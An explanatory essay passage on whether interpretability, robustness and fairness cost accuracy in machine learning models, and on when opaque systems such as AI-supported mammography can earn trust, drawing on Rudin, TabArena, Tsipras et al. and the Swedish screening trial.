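The easiest way to try to reduce bias in a language model is to tell it in the prompt not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* reports that such prompts stop working once a hiring test includes realistic details. The study instead identified directions in the models' activations that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models were running. This reduced the bias to below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%, with little loss of performance. An employer that uses a model only through a company's website can't make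 this change, because it has no access to the activations.

### Separate thresholds

Changing the threshold requires no access to a model's internals. Suppose a network gives every patient in one group a score 0.1 higher than it gives similar patients in another. It ranks patients equally well within each group, so the AUCs match, but at a shared threshold of 0.5 it flags more of the healthy people in the first group. Raising that group's threshold to 0.6 removes the difference.

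Real models seem to have a similar problem. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two US hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups, although the statistical tests would have missed many differences smaller than about 0.07. False positive rates differed significantly between the groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. In the typical model at the first hospital, the group with the most false positives had 12 more per 100 healthy X-rays than the group with the fewest. Models built on an untrained image network showed the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on anything specific the others had learned.

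Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, but they didn't test setting a separate threshold for each group. Doing so would require the hospital to know each patient's race and to treat two people with the same score differently because of it, which may be illegal in uses such as lending. If the disease is more common in one group, equal error rates would also make a flag more likely to be correct for that group, and a doctor reading it would need to know that. The right thresholds would probably vary between hospitals, since the typical gap at the second hospital was only 6 false alarms per 100.

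## Does gaining one of these goals cost another?

A developer who insists that a model be readable, robust or fair has fewer models to choose from. The best model in the smaller set can't fit the training data better than the best one in the full set, but it may fit just as well. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, write the choice as

$$\min_{m} \; c(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}(m) \le \ell$$

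where $c(m)$ is the error of model $m$, $\mathcal{L}(m)$ measures how hard the model is to read, and $\ell$ is the most difficulty the developer will accept. Solving this for different values of $\ell$ gives the price of each step towards simplicity. In their toy example, a linear model estimates a child's age from height and weight. Its mean squared error is 2.04 if it uses neither and 0.25 if it uses both. The best model with height alone has an error of about 0.42, so leaving out weight costs 0.17. The more accurate formula is also harder to make sense of. It gives weight a negative coefficient, although heavier children are usually older, because it compares children of the same height.

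On new data the price can even be negative, since a simpler model has less room to memorise accidents of the training set.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

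One of her examples is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS used data from Broward County to produce a list of three rules with similar error rates. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Shorter models also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error. COMPAS isn't itself a deep network, though, so the example doesn't show that three rules could match the accuracy of a deep network.

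CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, it keeps an extra rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. The search is computationally hard in general, but it took under a minute on the Broward County data. Older methods such as CART, from 1984, add one question to a tree at a time without optimising the tree as a whole. Rudin therefore thinks it is unfair to compare CART with a modern network and conclude that readable models are inaccurate.

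She expects accurate simple models to exist because many datasets allow a large number of different models that are about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same murder. If the set of these models, called the "Rashomon set", is big and varied enough, it probably includes a simple one.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) attributes the effect to noise, meaning that the features don't fully determine the outcome. Suppose a simple model predicts that a certain tenth of a lender's applicants will default, but a complex model finds a subtle pattern that gives them a 55% chance of repaying. Predicting that they will repay raises overall accuracy by only one percentage point, because 45% of them default anyway. If the pattern meant they were all certain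 to repay, accuracy would rise by ten points.

Noise also leads analysts to choose simpler models. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), analysts who expect a complex model to do badly on new, noisy data restrict themselves to a simpler class, and a larger share of the models in that class are about equally good. The argument also assumes that most complex models have a simple one close to them. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that an accurate simple model exists if assumptions of this kind hold. Usually the only way to find out whether they hold for a particular hospital's records is to try a simple model.

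Credit data from a 2018 competition fit the theory well. The credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because the organisers didn't expect a readable model to do as well. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report these results:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
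| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model (readable) | 73.8% | 0.806 |

Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so most of these differences mean little. A decision tree with only seven end points had an accuracy of about 72%.

Readability can also improve accuracy indirectly. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records dating back to the 1880s. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But when power engineers could read the models, they noticed mistakes in the data and in the team's assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

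### How an additive model works

Several of the most accurate readable models are additive. An additive model has a separate curve for each feature and sums their values:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the expected outcome, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, $f_i$ is the curve for feature $x_i$, and $g$ is a fixed conversion, which is needed when the outcome is a probability but not when it is an amount of money. In a linear model, every curve is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model was additive, plus ten terms for pairs of features.

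*InterpretML* (2019) describes the explainable boosting machine, which learns the curves by cycling through the features. At each step, it trains a small decision tree on one feature to predict the remaining errors, adds a small fraction of the result to that feature's curve, and moves on to the next feature. The steps are so small that the order of the features doesn't matter. To make a prediction, the model looks up one value on each curve and adds the values.

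Suppose it learns from four applicants whose limits come from the small credit network:

| | Income 1 | Income 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Savings 2 | 6 | 4 |

The starting value is the average limit, 3.25. Applicants with savings of 1 have limits that average 1.75 below it, and those with savings of 2 have limits that average 1.75 above. If each step covers a hundredth of the distance, the savings curve first moves to −0.0175 and +0.0175. The income curve then moves to +0.0025 and −0.0025. After many rounds, the savings curve settles at −1.75 and +1.75 and the income curve at +0.25 and −0.25.

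An applicant with savings and income of 1 now gets 3.25 − 1.75 + 0.25 = 1.75, although the network gave her 1. All four predictions are wrong by 0.75 because an additive model must use the same income curve for everyone, while in the network the effect of income depends on savings.

A pair term for savings and income together would remove the error but make the model somewhat harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates this with bicycle rentals, which peak at both rush hours on working days but only around midday on days off. A model with pair terms spreads the effect of the hour over a curve and seven two-dimensional surfaces. The paper proposes a model that instead uses one curve for working days and one for days off. This model closes 83% of the gap in error between a plain additive model and one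 with pair terms. In a study, 25 participants also answered questions more accurately from its graphs than from the heatmaps that usually display pair terms.

A readable curve accurately shows what its model does but may still misrepresent the world. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different algorithms for fitting generalised additive models (GAMs) gave different insights. A doctor who sees risk jump at a certain age has learned how this model behaves, but another equally accurate model might show no jump.

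### How much accuracy does readability cost on tables?

Simple models have long done well on tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

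That conclusion allows for a smaller loss of accuracy, and *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of models for tables, suggests there is one. It rates models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. The best version of the explainable boosting machine scored 1292, and a deep network called RealMLP scored 1569. With a 277-point lead, the network should win about 83% of comparisons between the two.

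Most of the losses were modest, however. The best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower, on average, than the explainable boosting machine and 6.4% lower than RealMLP. If the explainable boosting machine were wrong about 20% of patients, for example, a method with 14.4% lower error would be wrong about roughly 17%. A lender might accept a difference of this size to have a model it can check, but among 10,000 patients the explainable boosting machine would make about 290 more mistakes.

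The largest recent benchmark of readable models, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 methods on 216 datasets. It compared them only with one another, not with ordinary deep networks, so it can't show how large this gap is. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, generally did best at predicting numbers, but no stable ranking emerged for yes-or-no questions. A developer who switches to a network after one readable method does poorly may therefore have given up on readable models too early. The paper also reports an "interpretability tax" in computing, since methods that look for very compact models took significantly longer to train.

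Additive models do worst where the outcome depends on many features in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they lose performance on such data, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tables generally. Some researchers have therefore tried to make the networks themselves readable. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, train an ordinary network on a table, use a sparse autoencoder to separate its last hidden layer into features, and base the prediction on a weighted sum of those features. They report F1 scores, which take both missed cases and false alarms into account and have a maximum of 1:

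| Model | Income | Gestures | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.815 | 0.638 | 0.942 |
| Ordinary network | 0.796 | 0.632 | 0.870 |
| XNNTab | 0.795 | 0.634 | 0.878 |
| Decision tree | 0.787 | 0.448 | 0.844 |
| Logistic regression | 0.782 | 0.224 | 0.476 |

XNNTab performs almost as well as the network it comes from. The gesture scores also show that simple models don't do well on every table. But calling XNNTab "fully interpretable", as Elhadri and colleagues do, is an overstatement. They label features with rules, and each rule picks out only some of the cases that strongly activate its feature. One rule in the income data, about women of 18 or younger who work fewer than 25 hours a week, covers only 24% of those cases, and some features get no rule. A forest-cover prediction uses 115 active features on average, too many for most readers to follow.

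*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents a method that builds a new linear formula for each case. A large pretrained network finds similar rows in the training data, and the method fits the formula partly to the network's predictions for those rows. Across 386 evaluations, the method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the pretrained network, and it beat CatBoost, a strong tree-based model, in 266. The contributions of an applicant's features add up exactly to her score, but they don't explain why the network selected certain other people as similar to her, so a shortcut in that step could go unnoticed.

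### Why images and language are different

Rudin's argument is strongest for tables such as loan or court records, where the outcome is noisy and each column already means something, so a rule about just three columns can be useful. Simple rules don't suit images as well, because a rule about three pixels is almost worthless. Rudin also points out that a picture of a chair always contains a chair, so there is little noise to make simple and complex models equally good. Complex neural networks dominate both vision and language, as her theory would predict. Medical images fall in between, because experts may disagree about a diagnosis but a model still has to start from pixels.

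For images, Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, such a network matches its head, throat and feathers to patches of training photographs and adds up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. The matches determine the answer, so they aren't a post hoc explanation. But a deep network still calculates how similar two patches are, and a viewer may think the colour matched when the network responded to the background.

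One reply to Rudin is that doctors should use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites this argument and adds that readable models can't adequately handle many real problems. The argument holds only if the black box is more accurate in practice. The pneumonia networks of the 1990s had the best test scores, but a hospital that followed them might have sent home patients with asthma.

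Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would make companies publish the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. The weaker rule suits the evidence better, because it doesn't assume which kind of model will be more accurate and would show buyers how much accuracy they would give up for interpretability. It would also put pressure on companies that profit from keeping a simple formula secret.

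### A provable conflict between accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a task in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. The model must predict a label that is either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 if the label is +1 or −0.03 if it is −1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 matches the label 99.9% of the time.

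An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the weak features' averages from 0.03 to −0.03, so that they look exactly like features from the other label. The strong feature barely moves. A model that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time, while one that averages the weak features is right about 0.1% of the time.

Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help. In 5% of ordinary cases, the weak features contradict the strong one because the strong one is wrong. After an attack, they usually contradict it although it is right. The two situations look the same, so a model that gets one right gets the other wrong. To be right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs, a model must side with the weak features in at least 80% of the contradictions. Under attack it can then be right at most 19% of the time. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability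 $p$ and the model's ordinary error rate is $\delta$,

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

This proves that the conflict is possible, but it may not arise with ordinary photographs. People recognise objects accurately and hardly notice tiny changes to pixels. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured distances between pictures in common image collections. Pictures from different classes were further apart than twice the usual limit on how much an attack can change a picture. Some function could therefore classify all those pictures correctly and keep its answers under attack. The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods that fail to find such a function. Nobody has a method that reliably finds one, so developers may still have to trade some accuracy for robustness, even though this isn't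 inevitable.

Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that making a network robust now reduces its accuracy less than it used to. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained network from 2018 was almost 8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one, but the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison is about 1.2 points behind. Some of this gain comes from larger networks and more training data, which would have helped an ordinary network too, so robustness probably still lowers accuracy by more than 1.2 points. Networks trained so that their robustness can be proved still lose much more accuracy.

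Robustness may help interpretability. Tsipras and colleagues also found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks followed visible features of the images, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise to people.

### When does fairness cost accuracy?

Whether fairness reduces accuracy depends on how fairness is defined. Suppose two groups have 100 loan applicants each, of whom 50 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 80 people. Its error rate is zero in both groups, so requiring equal error rates doesn't reduce its accuracy. But if the lender must have equal approval rates and approves 40 people in each group, it has to reject ten in group A who would repay and accept ten in group B who wouldn't, and accuracy falls to 90%. Any other shared approval rate between 30% and 50% also causes 20 mistakes.

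Real models aren't perfect, and a fairer one may have nearly the same accuracy. Rudin and colleagues describe software that lists every short decision tree whose performance on a dataset is close to the best. For the COMPAS data, one such list has 1,365 trees. A court could search them for the tree with the smallest gap in false positive rates between groups, though the conflict between fairness measures that Chouldechova proved would still apply to every tree.

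The measured loss can also be an illusion. Suppose 50 people in each group would really repay, but the lender's old records wrongly mark 20 of those in group B as bad risks:

| Model | Accuracy according to the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approves 50 in A and 30 in B, as the records suggest | 100% | 90% |
| Approves the 50 in each group who would repay | 90% | 100% |

The fair model appears to lose ten percentage points of accuracy but actually gains ten. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that training with a fairness constraint can recover the most accurate model, under certain assumptions about how the labels became biased.

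But the records look the same whether they are biased or group B really repays less often. In the second case, approving 50 people in group B would give at least 20 of them loans they can't repay. An equal approval rate also doesn't identify which 20 extra people to approve. To find out, the lender needs other evidence, such as a check of a sample of old files or the results of lending to a small random group of applicants it would normally reject.

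### Unequal benefits from robustness

Adversarial training can make a network more robust on average but help some classes much less than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of pictures in every class:

| Class | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 93% | 67% |
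| Cat | 65% | 17% |

Networks with ordinary training showed a less severe disparity on unaltered images. Cats are harder to classify anyway, but adversarial training widened the difference.

A made-up blood test shows one way this can happen. Healthy people's readings average 7, with a standard deviation of 1, and sick people's average 13, with a standard deviation of 2. If both groups are equally large, the cutoff with the fewest errors is about 9.22, which gives false alarms for 1.3% of healthy people and misses 3.0% of sick people. If the cutoff must also allow for readings that are off by up to 1 in the worst direction, the best choice rises to about 9.66, because healthy readings are tightly packed and an upward shift would push many of them over the lower cutoff. On accurate readings, the higher cutoff reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises missed cases to 4.7%, so the extra robustness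 leads to more errors for the group whose readings vary more.

The classes in CIFAR-10 are animals and vehicles, so Xu and colleagues' result isn't direct evidence of discrimination between people. But it gives a hospital a reason to measure robustness separately for each group of patients. Xu and colleagues reduced the disparity by giving more weight to the classes with poor results and by varying the size of the changes made to images during training.

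### One score for every goal

Buyers often want a single number for trustworthiness. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a set of tests for language models, measures eight aspects of it, and its leaderboard averages the eight scores. In *Benchmarking Trust* (2024), Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues propose a score that combines fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety.

Averages let a high score on one goal make up for a low score on another. Two invented models illustrate the problem:

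| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95 | 80 |
| Robustness | 75 | 65 |
| Interpretability | 20 | 70 |
| Fairness | 90 | 65 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |
| Average with accuracy counted twice | 75 | 72 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 65 |

The models tie on the plain average. X ranks higher if accuracy counts twice, and Y ranks higher if models are compared by their lowest score. Choosing a formula means choosing how much a high score on one goal can make up for a low score on another, and that choice depends on how the model is used. For example, an applicant who can't contest a decision gains little from the model's resistance to blurred images.

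The numbers also have very different meanings. An accuracy of 95 could mean that the model is right 95 times out of 100, but an interpretability of 20 has no such meaning. Billa and colleagues avoid scoring readability across different kinds of model because they know of no consistent, objective way to do it. Even the fairness score depends on how fairness is defined, and a different measure could reverse the order of X and Y.

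A hospital can avoid a combined score by setting a minimum for each goal. If it requires at least 60 for interpretability and at least 80 for fairness, the first requirement rules out X and the second rules out Y, so it has to keep looking. It would not have learned this from two averages of 70.

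## Can a system earn trust while its workings stay unexplained?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients had good reason to take both drugs, because the drugs helped. Some defenders of opaque systems in medicine think a deep network should only have to meet the same standard.

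Medicine also has examples of convincing explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to milder operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. It took a series of trials to show that they were wrong. Researchers also gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because those people developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail there. So a plausible explanation of why a treatment should work is much weaker evidence than a successful trial.

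### Justified belief without an explanation

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe the process. People could reasonably believe their eyes long before anyone understood the retina, for example. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this view to medical AI. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that medical staff are justified in trusting a dose if the program is reliable. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is:

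- *Verification and validation* compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis* checks whether a result reflects the thing being modelled or is an artefact of the model.
- *Its history of use* includes both successes and failures.
- *Expert knowledge* covers the judgement of people who know the field.

None of these requires anyone to follow the program's calculations.

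Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can solve the problem of opacity. A heatmap meant to show how a network recognises skin cancer comes from another algorithm, and a doctor needs some reason to trust that one too. This objection is fair for post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to inherently interpretable models. Durán and Jongsma do accept that transparency could add to the evidence that a system is reliable.

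A harder problem for reliabilism is deciding which cases to count. Suppose the dosing program is right for 98% of all patients but only 70% of those with kidney disease. A patient with kidney disease belongs to both groups, and the program is reliable for only one of them. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A similar problem arose in practice with Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Durán and Jongsma mention that its reliability differed between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. A good record is therefore a reason for trust only if it comes from similar patients in a similar place.

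Even a reliable prediction doesn't determine what a doctor should do. Suppose an algorithm detects that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both can say they are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They also discuss this gap between believing a result and acting on it. The gap isn't specific to black boxes, since a doctor who understood every weight in the network would still have to decide whether to give the antibiotics.

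### Is running the model enough?

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both. The argument starts from a contract, which specifies the tasks a model should perform, the data it will meet and what counts as success. A model's trustworthiness is then

$$P(S = 1 \mid B)$$

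where $S = 1$ means that the model fulfils the contract and $B$ is the available evidence about its behaviour. Shen distinguishes four levels of access to a model:

| Level | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because she doesn't know the model exists |
| 1 | Run it in a limited way |
| 2 | Run it at will on any input |
| 3 | Run it at will and also understand how it works |

Someone at level 2 can try the model on any task and any data, so she can collect whatever evidence she needs about its behaviour and doesn't need level 3. But understanding without testing is rarely enough for anything complicated. Programmers test their software even after reading all the code, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth warned users about bugs in a program because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

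The claim that level 2 is enough is true almost by definition if "at will" means without limit. Real testers have limited time and data, so they can't rule out very rare errors. Shen admits that testing can take enormous effort and that interpretability can reduce it. For example, researchers found that an image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoons in the pictures. Anyone who knows this can predict that the classifier will do badly on sauce without a spoon, but a tester who doesn't know it might never think to remove the spoon. Understanding is also useful when nobody can state the contract precisely. A person may see that a model is unfair before she can say which definition of fairness it violates.

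Interpretability may be unnecessary in principle and still be the only practical way to find some errors. Shen thinks it is better at revealing faults than at proving that a model will perform well. Even dozens of findings that a network has learned sensible things are a poor substitute for testing it.

### Are human experts easier to understand?

*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* ends by asking what networks are supposed to be opaque compared to. Søgaard imagines a doctor called Mary who has seen many patients with sleep apnea, all of whom happened to have bushy eyebrows. Sleep apnea is a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. When Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, describes his breathing problems, Mary diagnoses him with it. He noticed her looking at his eyebrows and suspects they influenced her, so he complains to the health authorities. They would probably struggle to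 find out whether he is right. Mary may not know herself, since people's reports about their own motives are often unreliable, and she may have forgotten the faces of the patients who gave her the bias.

A network does too many calculations for anyone to follow, but they could at least be printed. A hospital could also give a network Eric's case twice, once with bushy eyebrows and once with thin ones, and compare the diagnoses. The hospital can't run this test on Mary because she would remember Eric.

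Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that such differences have led to a double standard. People who judge whether a borrower will repay or a prisoner will reoffend often rely on hunches. One researcher they quote thinks such decisions depend largely on the first few seconds and on whether the official likes the applicant. Officials can still give reasons, but may have invented them afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but object to rules that demand access to a system's internal workings. They prefer the sort of explanation people give one another, such as "your income is too low for these repayments".

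Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, but denies that concern about its opacity is therefore mistaken. This seems right, because if nobody can find out whether a judge was biased, replacing her with a program that is equally hard to question does not help the defendant.

We also have reasons to expect more from a machine than from a person. A loan officer who dislikes beards can turn away only his own customers, but if many banks use the same network, it can shut a person out of all of them. The kinds of reasons people give for their actions are also little help in finding a technical fault. Pomerleau would not have learned that his driving network was following the grass from being told that it was trying to stay on the road. And people have a right to keep some of their thoughts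 private, but a credit model has no such right.

Something opaque can still deserve trust, since otherwise we would have to stop trusting doctors. But we want evidence that a doctor is competent, and the comparison with doctors gives no reason to accept a network without similar evidence.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence of this kind comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists examined each mammogram, a standard procedure called double reading. In the other group, software based on a deep network first estimated the risk of cancer. According to *AI software as a third reader in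 breast cancer screening*, mammograms with a low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist and those with a high risk to two. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
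| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI procedure would pass if this rate was no more than 20% higher than under standard reading. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed. This is good evidence that AI support didn't make interval cancers much more common. The 12% difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so the trial doesn't establish that AI support made them less common.

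The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it needs careful interpretation. The published rates and sensitivities imply that the AI group had about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers, compared with about 262 and 93 in the control group. So screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the interval afterwards. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused symptoms. The gain in sensitivity held for invasive cancer but not for cancer that was still confined to where it started.

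*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the procedure also cut the reading workload by 44.3%, and that about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single radiologist. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

Large screening programmes in Germany and Denmark have had similar results. In Germany, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither programme assigned women to AI at random, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the improvement.

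### What the radiologists contributed

A radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial. The results therefore justify trusting radiologists who use the software as they did in the trial, but are little evidence of how the network would do alone. When the software marks a suspicious area, a radiologist can judge it for herself without knowing how the network found it. But if the network wrongly gives a cancer a low risk score, only one radiologist looks at the image, and the low score may make her less alert.

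The trial's design can catch the consequences of such mistakes, whether the network relied on a shortcut or failed for some other reason, because a missed cancer that grows quickly enough will become an interval cancer. This is a big advantage over a test on old records. The pneumonia networks of the 1990s looked good on old records, but a trial in which a network decided whom to send home would have counted any extra deaths among patients with asthma. A trial is a good reason to trust a system, but it is a terrible way to find errors that someone could have found earlier. In the pneumonia case, patients would have died before the trial revealed a fault that people could see beforehand in a readable model.

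The trial also partly answers the worry that doctors can't combine an opaque output with their other evidence. If radiologists gave the risk scores too much weight, or counted the same sign of cancer twice, the trial's results already include any harm those mistakes did to their performance.

### Do explanations help people rely on a system correctly?

When a person makes the final decision, the most accurate model doesn't always give the best results. Suppose a doctor uses one of three tools to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the answer is right whenever she accepts good advice or overrules bad advice:

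| Tool | Good advice | Good advice overruled | Bad advice overruled | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 90 | 0 | 1 | 91 |
| Explained, and she spots errors | 86 | 1 | 9 | 94 |
| Explained, and she feels reassured | 86 | 0 | 1 | 87 |

A less accurate tool can be the better choice if its explanations help the user notice when it is wrong. If they only make the user more comfortable, the results will be worse than with a more accurate tool that offers no explanations.

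The experiments Shen reviews point towards the second danger. People relied more on transparent models than on black boxes even when the transparent models performed worse, and they were less able to correct mistakes made by interpretable models. In older research on automation, people who learned why a system had made an error trusted it more, even when the extra trust was unwarranted. A different display or task might give different results, but these findings show that developers can't assume an explanation will help, even if it is perfectly faithful.

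Too little trust can also be dangerous. Shen compares two accidents. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, the pilots kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed, and the plane crashed. The captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia left the route set by the navigation computer and hit a reef. Trust should match how well a system performs, so more trust is an improvement only when people have too little.

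Plain facts about a model's behaviour may be more useful for deciding when to trust it than an account of its reasoning. A doctor who reads that a network often gives false alarms on portable scans knows when to be careful, whereas she would have to work this out for herself from a heatmap. Shen suggests that developers prepare such evidence much as lawyers prepare a case for a jury, because most users have neither the time nor the training to gather it. Hospitals can then test whether the evidence helps by giving the tool to some doctors with it and to others without it.

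### A trial covers only what it tested

A drug company can make the same molecule for decades, but developers change networks often, and hospitals change the equipment that supplies the images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates version 1.2 of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 stored mammograms from five screening services, the system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and cleared slightly fewer healthy women. These percentages aren't comparable with the Swedish ones, because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and the first reader worked alone. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the threshold at which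 the system flags a mammogram.

Nobody needed to understand the network to discover this. But the stored images came from the same health service, so the result is a warning to anyone applying a trial in one country to patients in another. Software updates raise a similar problem, because the Swedish trial is evidence about the version it used. A hospital that installs an update needs some reason to think the evidence still applies.

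Even a huge trial provides little evidence about rare groups. The benefit in Sweden was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. But a group that makes up one in 1,000 women would have had only about 53 members in the AI half of the trial, and at that half's overall cancer rate, fewer than one would be expected to have cancer. The network could miss every cancer in this group without noticeably affecting the results. So the argument that opacity hides errors still holds for such groups, and understanding what the network responds to might be the only practical way to protect them.

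### What a rejected applicant is owed

A lender may be justified in using a network that rejects only 1% of good borrowers, but a rejected applicant still doesn't know whether she was wrongly rejected.

Cancer screening differs from lending because the patient and the doctor want the same thing, and further tests can show whether a flagged woman has cancer. A lender may profit from a decision that harms an applicant. Shen treats this as a separate problem, in which a person has to trust both a tool and the people who use it on her. Similarly, one country may be confident that another's nuclear weapons work and still fear how it will use them. The theorem about running a model at will is also of little help to the applicant, since the lender can run the model that way and she can't.

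The law requires explanations for some decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to identify the main factors behind a refusal of credit. Shen thought in 2022 that European data protection law required less explanation than people often assumed, but the ruling in CK's case has since strengthened that requirement.

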